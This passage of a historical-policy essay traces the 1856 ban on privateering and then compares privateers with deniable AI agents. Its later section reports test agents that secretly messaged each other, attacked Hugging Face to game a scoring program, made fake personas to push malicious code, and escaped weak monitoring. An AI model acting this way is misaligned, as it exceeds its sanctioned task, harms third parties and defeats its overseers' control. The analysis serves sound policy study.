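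The claim that strong navies no longer needed privateers thus fits Britain well, but it is wrong for the United States in 1856. France is a less certain case. Its navy was weaker than Britain's, so raiding British trade remained an obvious strategy, but it could raid with its own warships and had an alliance with Britain to protect.

It also does not easily explain the date. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh attribute the decline of privateering partly to the state's growing ability to raise taxes and maintain a large permanent navy. They argue that earlier governments were short of money and so used privateers. The eighteenth-century Royal Navy relied heavily on borrowing, and when it ran out of cash it issued Navy Bills, which began to earn interest after six months.

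But Tabarrok and Nowrasteh describe tax systems as generally inefficient until the late nineteenth century, well after the Declaration. Britain had paid for a very large navy long before then. Its fleet grew from 278 ships in 1783 to 338 in 1815, by the count Hillmann and Gathmann use. If a strong navy was reason enough to abolish privateering, Britain could have proposed a ban at any time after Waterloo. Instead, the United States proposed one in the 1820s, and Britain did not accept it.

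In 1823 John Quincy Adams, then US secretary of state, asked Britain, France and Russia to end the capture of merchant ships by both privateers and warships. France and Russia were sympathetic but would not agree without Britain. Crawford says the talks with Britain failed for reasons mostly unconnected with captures at sea, but Britain still opposed the plan when Adams revived it as president. More generally, he writes, most Britons were unwilling to give up the advantage their navy gave them in economic warfare. In 1856 British ministers were able to get a ban on privateering and keep most of that advantage.

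### Competition for sailors

Privateers competed with the Royal Navy for men. In 1744, 1757 and 1781, between 11 and 14 per cent of Britain's maritime workforce was serving on privateers, according to figures that Hillmann and Gathmann take from the historian David Starkey. Privateering attracted sailors because a voyage had a fixed length, the crew could leave at the end of it, and each man's share of a prize might be larger than in the navy. The navy had to fill its ships by force. During the Seven Years' War, the government required a third of every privateer's crew to be landsmen, which left more experienced sailors for the navy.

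Hillmann and Gathmann doubt that British privateering declined because of pressure from the navy, though it would not be surprising if admirals had wanted to get rid of privateers, which competed with the navy for sailors. If the navy had become desperate enough for men to squeeze privateers out, they reason, it should have taken a growing share of the country's sailors. The number of men in the navy for each one on merchant ships and privateers did rise from 1.90 in the war of 1739–1748 to 2.12 in the Seven Years' War, but it was down to 1.12 in the Napoleonic War. The test is not conclusive, because these figures count the men the navy had, not the men it needed, and a falling ratio could even mean that the shortage was getting worse. But Hillmann and Gathmann also cite earlier work that found little sign that naval lobbying had much effect on privateers.

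There is even less sign in 1856 that the navy arranged the ban for its own benefit. Admiral Colchester led the attack on the Declaration in the Lords, and when Lord Hardwicke worried about finding sailors for the navy, he blamed the Declaration's rule about neutral cargo rather than privateers. If the navy had arranged the ban, its supporters in Parliament would probably have been more pleased with the treaty.

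### The American navy after 1880

The argument that steam had made privateers obsolete by 1856 relies mostly on conditions that arose a generation later. By 1883 steamers made up more than half of British merchant tonnage, and a raider under sail would have had trouble catching them. By the turn of the century the United States' merchant fleet had dwindled and its navy had grown considerably. Charles Stockton, the US Navy's leading expert on international law, observed that the two countries had changed places, since Britain now had a huge merchant fleet to protect and depended on imported food, while the United States could feed itself. Mahan wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt in 1904 that what had been expedient "to our weakness of a century ago is not expedient to our strength today".

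Mahan was the best-known advocate of the new kind of navy. In *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890), he argued that raiding trade never decided a war between two modern navies, and his readers concluded that a serious power needed a fleet of battleships. Yet his war plan from the same year called for the United States to arm every merchant ship that was fast enough and send them all to raid the enemy's trade. He hoped the enemy would scatter its fleet to chase them, so that the American battle fleet could attack the ships that remained.

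Converted merchant ships therefore still had a military use more than thirty years after the Declaration. Choate's claim that conversion had become impractical is hard to reconcile with this or with later events. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Maritime Security* describes how ships that civilians owned and ran at a profit in peacetime served widely as naval auxiliaries in both world wars. Steam had not ended the practice of turning merchant ships into warships, but navies had the money and officers to take the ships over themselves.

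The change also affected how naval officers earned their living. The legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo examined this in *The De-Privatization of American Warfare* (2007), an article on why the United States gave up privateering. For most of the nineteenth century the US Navy, like the privateers, expected to fight mainly by attacking trade, and its officers could hope for prize money. Late in the century it began to prepare for battles between fleets, which would offer few merchant ships to capture. According to Crawford, Parrillo argues that prize money then mattered less to officers, and that this may have been decisive in Congress's decision to abolish prize money in 1899. Until then, Congress had justified paying sailors less than soldiers because sailors could earn prizes. The new law made their pay roughly equal.

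In 1854 Buchanan had compared navy cruisers with privateers, and as far as profit was concerned, his comparison remained true of the United States Navy for another 45 years. An American officer who captured a merchant ship in the war with Spain in 1898 could still expect a share of the proceeds. After 1899 American officers fought for a salary, and their pay finally gave some basis to Clarendon's contrast between naval officers and men who wanted only plunder.

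## State practice after 1856: what kept the ban in force

The American Civil War began in April 1861, after the Southern slave states broke away from the United States. Lemnitzer (2014), in *The Declaration of Paris and the American Civil War*, calls it the first major war fought under the Declaration's rules, though neither the Southern Confederacy nor the Northern Union had joined the treaty. On 17 April the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, invited shipowners to apply for letters of marque. He had almost no warships and his enemy had a huge merchant fleet, the position Marcy had described in 1856.

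Davis's privateers had mostly disappeared within about a year. Several of them caught merchant ships, which they should have failed to do if steam had made them obsolete, but they had great trouble selling the captured ships.

### Closing the ports

The Declaration contains no clause on ports, so a government that signed it could still let another country's privateers bring in captured ships and auction them. According to Hansard, the British foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, told the Commons on 3 June 1861 that Britain was barring the warships and privateers of both sides in the American Civil War from bringing prizes into any port in the United Kingdom or its possessions abroad. The orders had left for the colonies two days earlier.

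Under an ordinance of 1681, France let a privateer bring a prize into port for no more than 24 hours and did not allow the prize or its cargo to be sold there. Russell confirmed that the French rule covered only privateers. In December the Brazilian foreign minister explained his country's rule in a letter printed in The Gazette. Brazil admitted a privateer only if she was in distress, brought no prizes and did not use the port as a base for attacks. He added that some other governments turned away warships as well.

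These harbour rules affected the Confederacy, even though it had not signed the Declaration, because they applied to every captain who wanted to enter. When a member asked whether the British order departed from earlier practice, Russell replied that Britain had hardly ever been neutral in a large war at sea, so there was little practice to depart from. He relied instead on the general right of any state to refuse entry to prizes, according to Hansard for 7 June.

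Lemnitzer's argument that the Declaration ended privateering by closing the world's ports therefore needs some qualification. The French rule was 175 years older than the Declaration, and Sweden and Denmark had announced theirs two years before it. The Declaration probably helped close ports indirectly. A government that used privateers had reason to admit other countries' prizes, because it would want the same favour in its own wars. The signatories had given up privateering and no longer needed that favour, so they lost little by refusing it.

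Port closure also required a new decision in each war. Bernard, in *A Historical Account of the Neutrality of Great Britain* (1870), records that Britain, France and Spain withdrew their neutrality regulations when the Civil War ended. When Austria went to war with Prussia and Italy in June 1866, Clarendon, who was foreign secretary again, had to issue new instructions to keep both sides from using British harbours for warlike purposes. The Gazette printed these instructions.

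### The arithmetic of a cruise

Privateers depended on ports to sell their prizes. Suppose a privateer's cruise costs $40,000 and takes five prizes worth $20,000 each. The prizes bring in $100,000 only if they all reach a port where the owners can sell them.

While neutral ports are open, the captain sends each prize to the nearest one and loses 30 per cent of the prizes' total value on the way, mostly to recapture and shipwreck. The rest sells for $70,000, so the cruise earns $30,000 after $40,000 in costs. When neutral ports close, every prize has to sail home past the enemy's patrols. If the loss rises to 70 per cent, sales bring in only $30,000 and the cruise loses $10,000. The owners break even when they lose 60 per cent of the prizes' value.

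The example probably understates the damage, because it assumes the captain still takes five prizes. If he can sell only at home, he has to hunt close to home, where the enemy's warships are looking for him. But owners do not always stop when the average cruise loses money. American owners kept sending ships out in the War of 1812 despite losing most of their prizes on the way home, presumably hoping for a capture much richer than average.

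A government can benefit from a cruise that would give private investors no return. If it spends $40,000 on a warship's cruise and the captain burns all five prizes, it earns nothing, but the enemy loses $100,000 worth of ships and cargo.

### Davis's privateers and Davis's navy

Naval Gazing (2020), a blog that draws on incomplete Confederate records, counts 25 privateers. Only nine captured any ships. They took 27 in total, and the *Jefferson Davis* of Charleston took eight of those.

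The cruise of the privateer *Jefferson Davis* is evidence against the view that steam had made sailing privateers useless by 1856. She was a sailing brig about 16 years old and a former slave ship. She slipped past a thin blockade in late June 1861 and stayed at sea for nearly two months. Only two of her prizes reached Southern ports for judgment. Union ships retook one and destroyed another, and the black cook of a third killed three of the prize crew and sailed that ship to New York. The *Jefferson Davis* ran aground in August while trying to enter port at St Augustine, Florida.

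Emerging Civil War's *Blockade, Privateering, and the 1856 Declaration of Paris* (2022) argues that closed foreign ports forced privateers to work near Confederate harbours and their prize courts. Naval Gazing puts more weight on the Union blockade. The dates suggest that both were necessary. Britain closed its ports at the beginning of June 1861, before the *Jefferson Davis* sailed, and captains kept sailing while they had a reasonable chance of getting prizes home. Privateering declined as the blockade tightened. If foreign ports had been open, captains could have avoided the blockade by selling their prizes abroad.

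Many would-be privateers turned to blockade-running, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *Commerce Raiders*. That fits what Hillmann and Gathmann found about British owners. The shift also makes the effect of the ports harder to measure, because the blockade raised profits from smuggling while cutting those from privateering.

The Union also tried punishment. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Confederate Commerce Raiders and Privateers*, Lincoln issued a warning two days after Davis's invitation that was meant to make privateering far more dangerous. In October 1861 his government tried the crew of the privateer *Savannah* for piracy in New York. The Confederacy threatened to kill Union prisoners in return. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the government gave up the prosecution and treated the men as prisoners of war.

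William Seward, Lincoln's secretary of state, also offered to join the Declaration without the Marcy amendment. Russell was ready to sign, but he wanted to add a written statement that Britain was taking on no obligation connected with the American war. According to *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*, he wanted this because the Union might argue that the treaty obliged Britain to treat Confederate privateers as pirates. Britain had recognised both sides as belligerents, so it accepted that the Confederacy could lawfully license privateers, but the Union denied this. Seward refused to accept the statement, and the negotiation ended.

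Russell would not punish Confederate privateers, although he had already stopped them from selling prizes in British ports. Closing the ports to prizes required no trials and no ruling on whether a privateer's commission was valid. It also let him formally treat both sides alike, even though the Union could still send its prizes home to New York.

That May, Russell also suggested to France that the two governments ask both American belligerents to accept only the two rules protecting cargo. Henry Adams, the son of the American minister in London, later complained that this violated the promise to treat the Declaration's rules as indivisible. As a neutral, Britain wanted safety for its cargoes first and was willing to deal with privateers separately. This does not fit well with the idea that Britain valued the Declaration mainly for the ban on privateering.

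Confederate warships did far more damage than the privateers. Britain's order also kept the warships' prizes out of British ports, but their crews drew wages, so they could burn what they captured. The most famous, the *Alabama*, came from a British shipyard. British officials ordered its seizure a day after it had sailed, and it took on its guns in the Azores. It sank more American merchant ships than any other warship before or since, according to Prologue Magazine.

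Closing ports to prizes did not stop commerce raiding. It may have made the raiding more destructive, because a captain who could not sell a captured ship had reason to burn it. It did not keep neutral states out of trouble either. Bernard, writing nearly five years after the war, said that the American government still felt wronged by Britain, chiefly over ships like the *Alabama*. Britain eventually paid for the damage, and the Center for Maritime Strategy points out that the money came from the government, not the shipbuilders. So the war's most expensive dispute with a neutral concerned state warships, which the Declaration had not banned.

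### Prussian volunteers and Spanish auxiliaries

Prussia and France had both signed the Declaration, so their war of 1870 was a better test of whether states would keep their promise. Prussia had the weaker navy and so more reason to break it. On 24 July it created a "volunteer naval force" of private ships by decree. The government offered premiums of 15,000 to 50,000 thalers for sinking a ship, depending on her size (Lemnitzer 2014, *‘Announcing Our Withdrawal from the Declaration’*). Crews paid for sinking ships would not need the prize courts and friendly ports that Davis's privateers had lacked.

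Whether this was privateering under another name depended on who would command the ships. Robert Bourke, the under-secretary for foreign affairs, gave the Commons a reasonable test in 1875. Volunteer seamen served under a commissioned officer, he said, while privateers made their own rules and fought for their own profit. Prussia's premiums looked like private profit, but real naval command would have kept the ships from making their own rules. The decree shows that a signatory with a weak navy still wanted private ships and thought it had to put them under the navy's name. We can't tell from it how such ships would have behaved, because the war was decided on land.

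The war also strained reciprocity. On 19 July the Prussian prime minister, Otto von Bismarck, had announced that his warships would spare private property on the high seas, whatever the French did. This was close to what Marcy had asked for, and it was an easy promise for a navy that could not expect to capture much. The promise does not seem to have lasted unchanged through the war. In correspondence published by the U.S. State Department, the American secretary of state, Hamilton Fish, asked whether a "new measure" would leave American ships as safe as before.

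Hansard for 29 July 1870 records that France restated the 1856 rules to the British government at the start of the Franco-Prussian War. According to Lemnitzer, disputes over French violations then led to the first serious challenge to the Declaration by a great power, and newly discovered letters by Bismarck show how far the quarrel escalated. Lemnitzer thinks the quarrel made any later reform of the rules almost impossible. Even so, neither France nor Prussia resumed issuing letters of marque.

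Spain had not agreed to the ban. It reserved its right to license privateers in a note to France in 1857 and again in a decree of 1898, at the start of its war with the United States. But the same decree, printed in the U.S. Naval War College's *International Law Documents*, instead set up a service of "auxiliary cruisers", merchant ships that would work with the navy under naval law. Spain also threatened to treat the officers of any ship that attacked it as pirates if the ship was not American or if foreigners made up a third of its crew. It evidently still worried about partly foreign crews like those that had sailed from Baltimore eighty years before.

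Neither the United States nor Spain issued letters of marque in their 1898 war, although the Declaration did not bind them toward each other. Fear of retaliation may have restrained them, but each also had better ways to fight. The American navy was much the stronger, and the American merchant fleet had shrunk, so Spanish privateers would have found few targets. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence that the ban had become a habit.

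Other governments treated the ban's reciprocity in different ways. Piggott prints a British order of 1860 that applied the Declaration in a possible war with China, which had not joined it. By contrast, Chile, which had joined, claimed it was free to use the old methods against Spain in the 1860s because Spain had not joined. The Declaration set no penalty for privateering, but French naval instructions of 1912 added one. France would prosecute a captured privateer's crew under its piracy laws if their government had joined the Declaration, and would treat them as prisoners of war if it had not.

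Governments eventually agreed on what separated a converted merchant ship from a privateer. A 1907 convention signed at The Hague required a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. Crawford explains that it was meant to reaffirm the 1856 ban while letting navies convert merchant ships. The United States refused to join because the convention did not protect private property at sea. It accepted the same definition only in 1961, when it ratified a later treaty on the high seas. Crawford says nobody seems to have noticed that this ended the country's old policy on privateering.

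### Britain tries to get out

Britain, which had gained most from the ban, also produced the most determined campaign against the Declaration. Critics raised the matter in the Commons in 1866 and 1867. On 13 April 1875 Alexander Baillie Cochrane, a Conservative, moved that Britain should take the opportunity to withdraw. Schenck, the American minister in London, sent home a full report in *General Schenck to Mr. Fish*.

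Cochrane compared Britain to a bull that other animals wanted to disarm, with letters of marque and the right of search as its two horns. He argued that the Declaration had never been ratified and that Russia had already rejected another part of the 1856 settlement, the limits on its forces in the Black Sea. By his figures, Britain owned 37 per cent of the world's merchant ships and 58 per cent of the world's steamers. He wanted to arm the big ocean steamers in wartime. Most of his supporters cared more about recovering the right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships. Cochrane quoted John Stuart Mill, who had called giving up that right "a national blunder".

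William Harcourt, a Liberal lawyer, was astonished that anyone would want privateers back. He said letters of marque were the weapon of countries with weak navies, and Britain was spending ten or eleven million pounds a year on the strongest navy in the world. He thought American reluctance to give up privateering was the best proof that the ban helped Britain. He also pointed out that Cochrane's motion would cancel the whole Declaration, including the ban and the rules on blockade. The indivisibility rule, aimed at the United States in 1856, now made it harder for Britain to keep some parts of the Declaration and drop others.

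Both sides cited the *Alabama*. Harcourt said that this single ship had driven American trade into neutral ships, making Britain, which was usually at peace, the world's carrier. Lord Charles Beresford, a naval officer, feared that Britain would lose its trade the same way in its next war. He expected a few losses to frighten merchants into using foreign ships, forcing British owners to sell or lay up their own. His fear was reasonable, but withdrawing from the Declaration would not have removed the danger, because enemy warships could still have captured British merchant ships, and withdrawal would have allowed enemy privateers to capture them too.

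Bourke argued that taking enemy goods out of neutral ships might hurt an enemy, but it also irritated friends and could turn them into enemies. He added that the list of contraband was growing as technology advanced, so Britain could still seize more than its critics supposed. In 1871 the powers had declared that no state could release itself from a treaty without the others' consent, and Bourke did not want Britain to be the first to test that declaration.

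Britain also had no good time to withdraw from the Declaration. William Forsyth, who wanted to withdraw, warned that if Britain waited until a war broke out, foreign governments would accuse it of having lulled them into a false sense of security. Withdrawing in peacetime would avoid that charge but annoy every trading nation at once, all to recover a power Britain had no immediate use for. Most British governments also had more pressing business.

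The House voted by 261 to 36 not to put Cochrane's motion to a vote. Schenck warned that this did not measure opinion on the Declaration itself, and that many more members would have supported withdrawal on its merits. Benjamin Disraeli had attacked the Declaration in 1862 and suggested finding a way to alter it, but now that he was prime minister, his under-secretary defended it. Politicians who disliked the Declaration evidently found it easier to keep to it than to withdraw.

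Bowles (1900), in *The Declaration of Paris of 1856*, still argued for Britain to denounce the treaty and resume its old rights. In a war, however, Britain would have wanted neutral ships to bring in its imported food safely, and the rule Bowles wanted to abandon gave them some protection. Britain did not denounce the treaty, and Spain joined it in 1908.

These debates support the view that the Declaration was a bargain, because its defenders repeatedly justified the loss of the old right of seizure by citing the end of privateering. They are weaker evidence about motives in 1856. Harcourt and Bourke were defending a treaty they had inherited, and unlike Clarendon in 1856, they knew about the *Alabama* and twenty years of profitable neutrality.

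### The war that never came

The evidence that port closure kept the ban in force for so long is thin. The Civil War is the only case in which a country with a weak navy licensed a substantial number of privateers against a rich merchant fleet, and closed ports, a blockade and the profits of smuggling all worked against the privateers at once. Prussia found a substitute for privateers in 1870, and in 1898 neither side had much reason to use them.

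The effect of state control is equally hard to separate from that of money. Governments may have preferred warships because naval officers obeyed orders, or because only a government could afford to burn its prizes. Either reason would have produced the same shift from privateers to cruisers. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *The Case Against Letters of Marque* argues that the ban has since become customary law, which would bind even countries that never signed the Declaration. That may be true now, but it cannot explain why Davis's shipowners gave up privateering in 1862.

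A war between Britain and the United States, which Clarendon had in mind, would have settled most of this. American captains would have had a long coast to shelter along, a far larger fleet than Davis's and plenty of British ships to chase. That war never came, so nobody found out whether closed neutral ports would have been enough to stop them.

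## Deniable AI agents: loss of control and diplomatic cost as reasons to renounce them

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan a task and carry it out over many steps with little human help. Some agents can now break into computer networks. A government could use one much as it once used a privateer, to take a rival's property without sending its own forces, and it could keep its role secret. A deniable AI agent is one that acts to a state's benefit while the government can plausibly deny any link to it.

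Two of the four explanations for the 1856 ban concern the trouble privateers caused their own governments by getting out of control and by starting quarrels with neutral states. AI agents could do both. Whether a state would renounce them for these reasons depends on how easily it could correct their behaviour and whether anyone could prove that they belonged to it.

### Who gives the orders

In the simplest arrangement, an intelligence service runs an AI agent and hides its own involvement. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that states already have "deniable networks" for launching attacks. Officials choose the targets and use a chain of computers and accounts to hide their role from the victim.

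A government may instead tolerate a private group that runs agents for money or out of conviction. Lohn describes cybercriminals whose home countries protect them from foreign victims and may influence or direct them. Some gangs include state hackers working in their spare time. The government may never give such a group an order, but it benefits when the group robs a rival.

Operators might also lose control of an agent, which might then keep running on computers in a country whose government finds it useful and leaves it alone. No public case seems to fit this description so far. Privateering offers no good parallel, because even the *Irresistible*, after sailors stole her from her captain, had a crew that a court could try.

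### A licence the victim could read

The main difference between deniable AI agents and privateers is that a privateer's letter of marque was public, because a captain had to show it to keep his prizes. Victims therefore usually knew which government to blame. A Portuguese owner who lost a ship to John Danels could find out that Danels held a commission from José Artigas, even if he could not recover the ship.

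An intelligence service has no use for such a document. A thief can use or sell stolen files without a court ruling on who owns them. A government that publicly licensed an agent would take the blame for the agent's attacks and gain very little.

### Seven hundred agents and a scoring program

The best evidence on whether agents stay within their instructions comes from two sets of tests in July 2026, one run by OpenAI and the other by a British government institute. Neither set involved a state operation against a rival.

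OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later examined the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

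OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Much of the trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Stuck agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored their work. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's version of the program did not perform the check that the agents were trying to get around.

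The agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their task. One agent stopped for that reason, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others declined to take part.

The agents were in a position like that of a privateer captain deciding whether to seize a ship whose neutrality was in doubt, because OpenAI had trained them to earn high scores and damage to Hugging Face did not affect their scores.

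METR acknowledges limits to its inquiry. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI tools that they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI's report agrees with METR's on the main facts, but it draws partly on METR's work, so the two are not fully independent.

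Later in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, in ten of which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created several fake personas to press for the code's approval. The project's maintainer refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

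Agents exceeded their task in ten of 122 runs, about 8 per cent, but the rate varied by model. Mythos 5, made by the AI company Anthropic, did so in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth, compared with one run in 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns against reading much into these numbers. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within the rules. It is also unclear how far the agents treated the situation as fiction in their reasoning.

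AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It points out that ordinary users never get models in this condition. But a state attacking a rival would want its agents set up this way, so the tests are a better guide to deniable agents than to ordinary products.

### Renounce them or supervise them?

Neither organisation gave up agents. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some of its training, cut more of its test systems off from the internet and began rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible. AISI is restricting internet access and introducing live monitoring of its tests. OpenAI sells AI models and AISI exists to test them, so both had strong reasons to carry on, as would a government with a useful agent.

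They also had reason to think that better control would work. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT. It also claims that the monitoring system it was using by late August, which it had improved with hindsight from the investigation, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards and badly needed good news. But even a much smaller improvement would make indiscipline a weak reason for renunciation. Although governments couldn't retrain privateer captains, they usually responded to misconduct by changing who got a licence.

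A state that wants to hide its role may find an agent harder to control. To supervise an agent, officials need a connection to it, a record of what it does and people to read that record, and each of these could lead an investigator back to them. A deniable agent might therefore run with less supervision than OpenAI's agents had, and OpenAI's supervision was poor. A team there had noticed agents using a message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

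A deniable AI agent could also harm its own sponsor. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents took full control of a group of the company's own research computers. If a deniable agent did the same to computers at its sponsor's defence ministry, or at an ally's, the sponsoring government might well renounce such agents.

The state-linked operators caught so far have kept people in charge of the main decisions. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that its model, Claude, did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work against roughly 30 targets, and the attackers broke into a handful of them. Humans picked the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and decided what to steal. They also had to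 check Claude's claims, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. One operation is weak evidence, but its organisers could have let the agent make these decisions and chose not to.

Tolerated groups are harder to supervise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, who used Claude against about fifty organisations. Some of the group's tools kept running while the operators were away. The group scouted foreign government networks and gathered military material of interest to a state, but its link to any government is unclear. It also concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims in China, whereas a privateer's commission at least specified whose ships he could take. If officials in Beijing were tolerating the group, they had good reason to regret it, though they could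 have dealt with the problem by arresting its members.

Loss of control therefore gives states a much stronger reason to stop tolerating agents they can't switch off than to give up agents their own officials can supervise.

### Following an attack home

Complaints from other governments restrain a state only if they reach the state responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught an autonomous agent in its systems, and it reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They learned who was responsible because OpenAI came forward five days later, which an intelligence service would not have done.

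*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why a victim can know a lot about an attack but little about who launched it. Most capable agents send their requests to a model that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own servers. The victim sees the break-in but not the account of the customer running the agent. The company has records of the account, but it can't see what the agent does in the outside world and doesn't know which of its many sessions to check.

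Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two. An authorised body, such as the police, places distinctive material where the agent is likely to read it, notes the time and asks the company to search its records for that material. In the simplest version, the material is an unusual reference number in a support message. An attacker could filter out odd strings, so the researchers also build the signal into content the agent needs for its task, and removing it stops the agent from working properly. They report good results in tests on real agents.

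The method works only if the company keeps honest records and cooperates. It does not work if the agent's model runs on the operator's own computers or if the company is helping the operator, and a state with its own AI industry could arrange either. It also identifies only an account, which may belong to another victim. Anthropic reports that one activist hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

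An example shows how much such gaps matter. Suppose a government expects to gain $10 million from an operation but would lose $40 million in trade and sanctions if other countries held it responsible. A chance of more than one in four of being held responsible would deter it. Suppose also that investigators have a 60 per cent chance of finding the operators, a 50 per cent chance of then tying them to the government and a 60 per cent chance of then convincing other countries. The combined chance is 18 per cent, so the expected loss is $7.2 million and the government goes ahead. If better tracing raises the chance of finding the operators to 90 per cent, the combined chance rises to 27 per cent, the expected loss is $10.8 million and the government drops the operation. With a letter of marque, all three chances would have been close to 100 per cent.

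Skill used to be another clue to who was behind an attack, because only a well-funded state could manage the most difficult operations. Anthropic says it is no longer a reliable sign, now that AI lets individuals and small groups run campaigns that recently took many experts. Investigators can still look at who benefits. In the same report, Anthropic links another operation to Russian state espionage partly because its targets included Ukrainian officials and drone makers. But a rival could choose targets that make someone else look guilty.

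Privateers' crews could also testify, as they did in the Baltimore trials. An AI agent may not know who it is working for. The people behind GTG-1002 told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, so even a complete record of its reasoning might have contained the wrong employer's name.

### Instructions, direction or control

Even if investigators identify the people who ran an agent, they still have to connect those people with a government. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by a group of European and Chinese experts, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution. An engineer may trace an attack to a computer, and a minister may blame a foreign government for it, but only legal attribution can establish that a state broke international law.

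The usual rule comes from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body. Article 8 of its articles on state responsibility makes a state responsible for private people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State". The international lawyer Kubo Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate tests. On his reading, if a ministry tells a criminal gang which company to rob, the state is responsible even if the ministry takes no further part. Brazil is among the governments that apply the article to cyber operations, according to a statement it made in 2021.

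A state's control over its proxies is difficult to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that arming and paying the contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force, did not make the United States responsible for their crimes, because nobody had shown that it controlled the operations in which the crimes took place. Chatham House (2026) says that such high thresholds often make it difficult to attribute the work of private hackers to a state.

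A state is responsible for what its own forces do, even when they disobey orders, and the same principle covers civilian officials. Britain would therefore probably be responsible for AISI's test agents if they had broken an international obligation, but a rejected piece of code hardly amounts to a breach.

| Arrangement | What an accuser would have to show |
|---|---|
| Agent that a state runs secretly | That officials operated it, whether or not it exceeded their orders |
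| Agent of a tolerated private group | That the state instructed, directed or controlled the group |
| Agent with nobody in command | That the state knew about it and failed to take reasonable steps |

The last row rests on due diligence, the principle that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory to harm foreign countries. Governments disagree about how far it applies to computer networks. One precedent is the *Alabama* case, in which Britain paid for damage done by a ship it neither owned nor commanded.

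Article 8 also refers to persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so a court would probably look for whoever set it running. International Law Blog (2026) describes a growing reliance on causation and foreseeability, which means asking whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct and whether the link was direct and predictable enough to justify blame. This would suit agents that exceed their orders. Since OpenAI and AISI have published what happened in July 2026, a government that released a poorly supervised agent could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

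Article 8 has the side effect of favouring governments that give private groups few orders. Giving fewer orders makes officials harder to hold responsible, but it also makes them less able to stop a group's agents from attacking the wrong target. A state that worries more about blame than about accidents may accept that loss of control.

### Accusing without proving

Governments don't have to wait for a court before assigning blame, and they seldom do. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (AP, 2026). Awareness would not satisfy Article 8, but it was enough for a public accusation, even with talks between the two presidents only weeks away. The dispute concerned copying rather than attacks by agents,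 so it shows only that Washington will blame a rival without claiming that the rival gave the orders.

KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless. China's foreign ministry had responded similarly to the GTG-1002 report the previous November. A spokesman said he was not familiar with the report and complained of "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). His complaint had some basis, because Anthropic had not explained publicly how it identified the hackers.

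A denial like this can be useful even if few people believe it. To answer it, the accuser has to publish evidence, which may show the next attacker what to avoid. The denial also gives the victim's government an excuse not to retaliate and other countries an excuse to stay out of the quarrel. Spain almost certainly knew that Americans were manning the ships that left Baltimore after 1815, but the captains held foreign commissions, and Spain and the United States went on negotiating over Florida.

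The Baltimore case also shows that foreign protests can lead a state to act against attacks it did not order, though the neutrality laws that followed restrained only private captains. A government under similar pressure today would probably start by prosecuting a troublesome group of hackers. That would satisfy some critics and require little sacrifice, and the government's intelligence service could keep running AI agents in secret.

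Some penalties don't require identifying a state. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them over ten days, before it publicly blamed anyone. Neutral ports had similarly turned away privateers' prizes. Bans work only while attackers depend on models that someone else runs, and OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to soon match the abilities of its own.

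## Deniable AI agents: a great-power bargain and stronger state forces as reasons to renounce them

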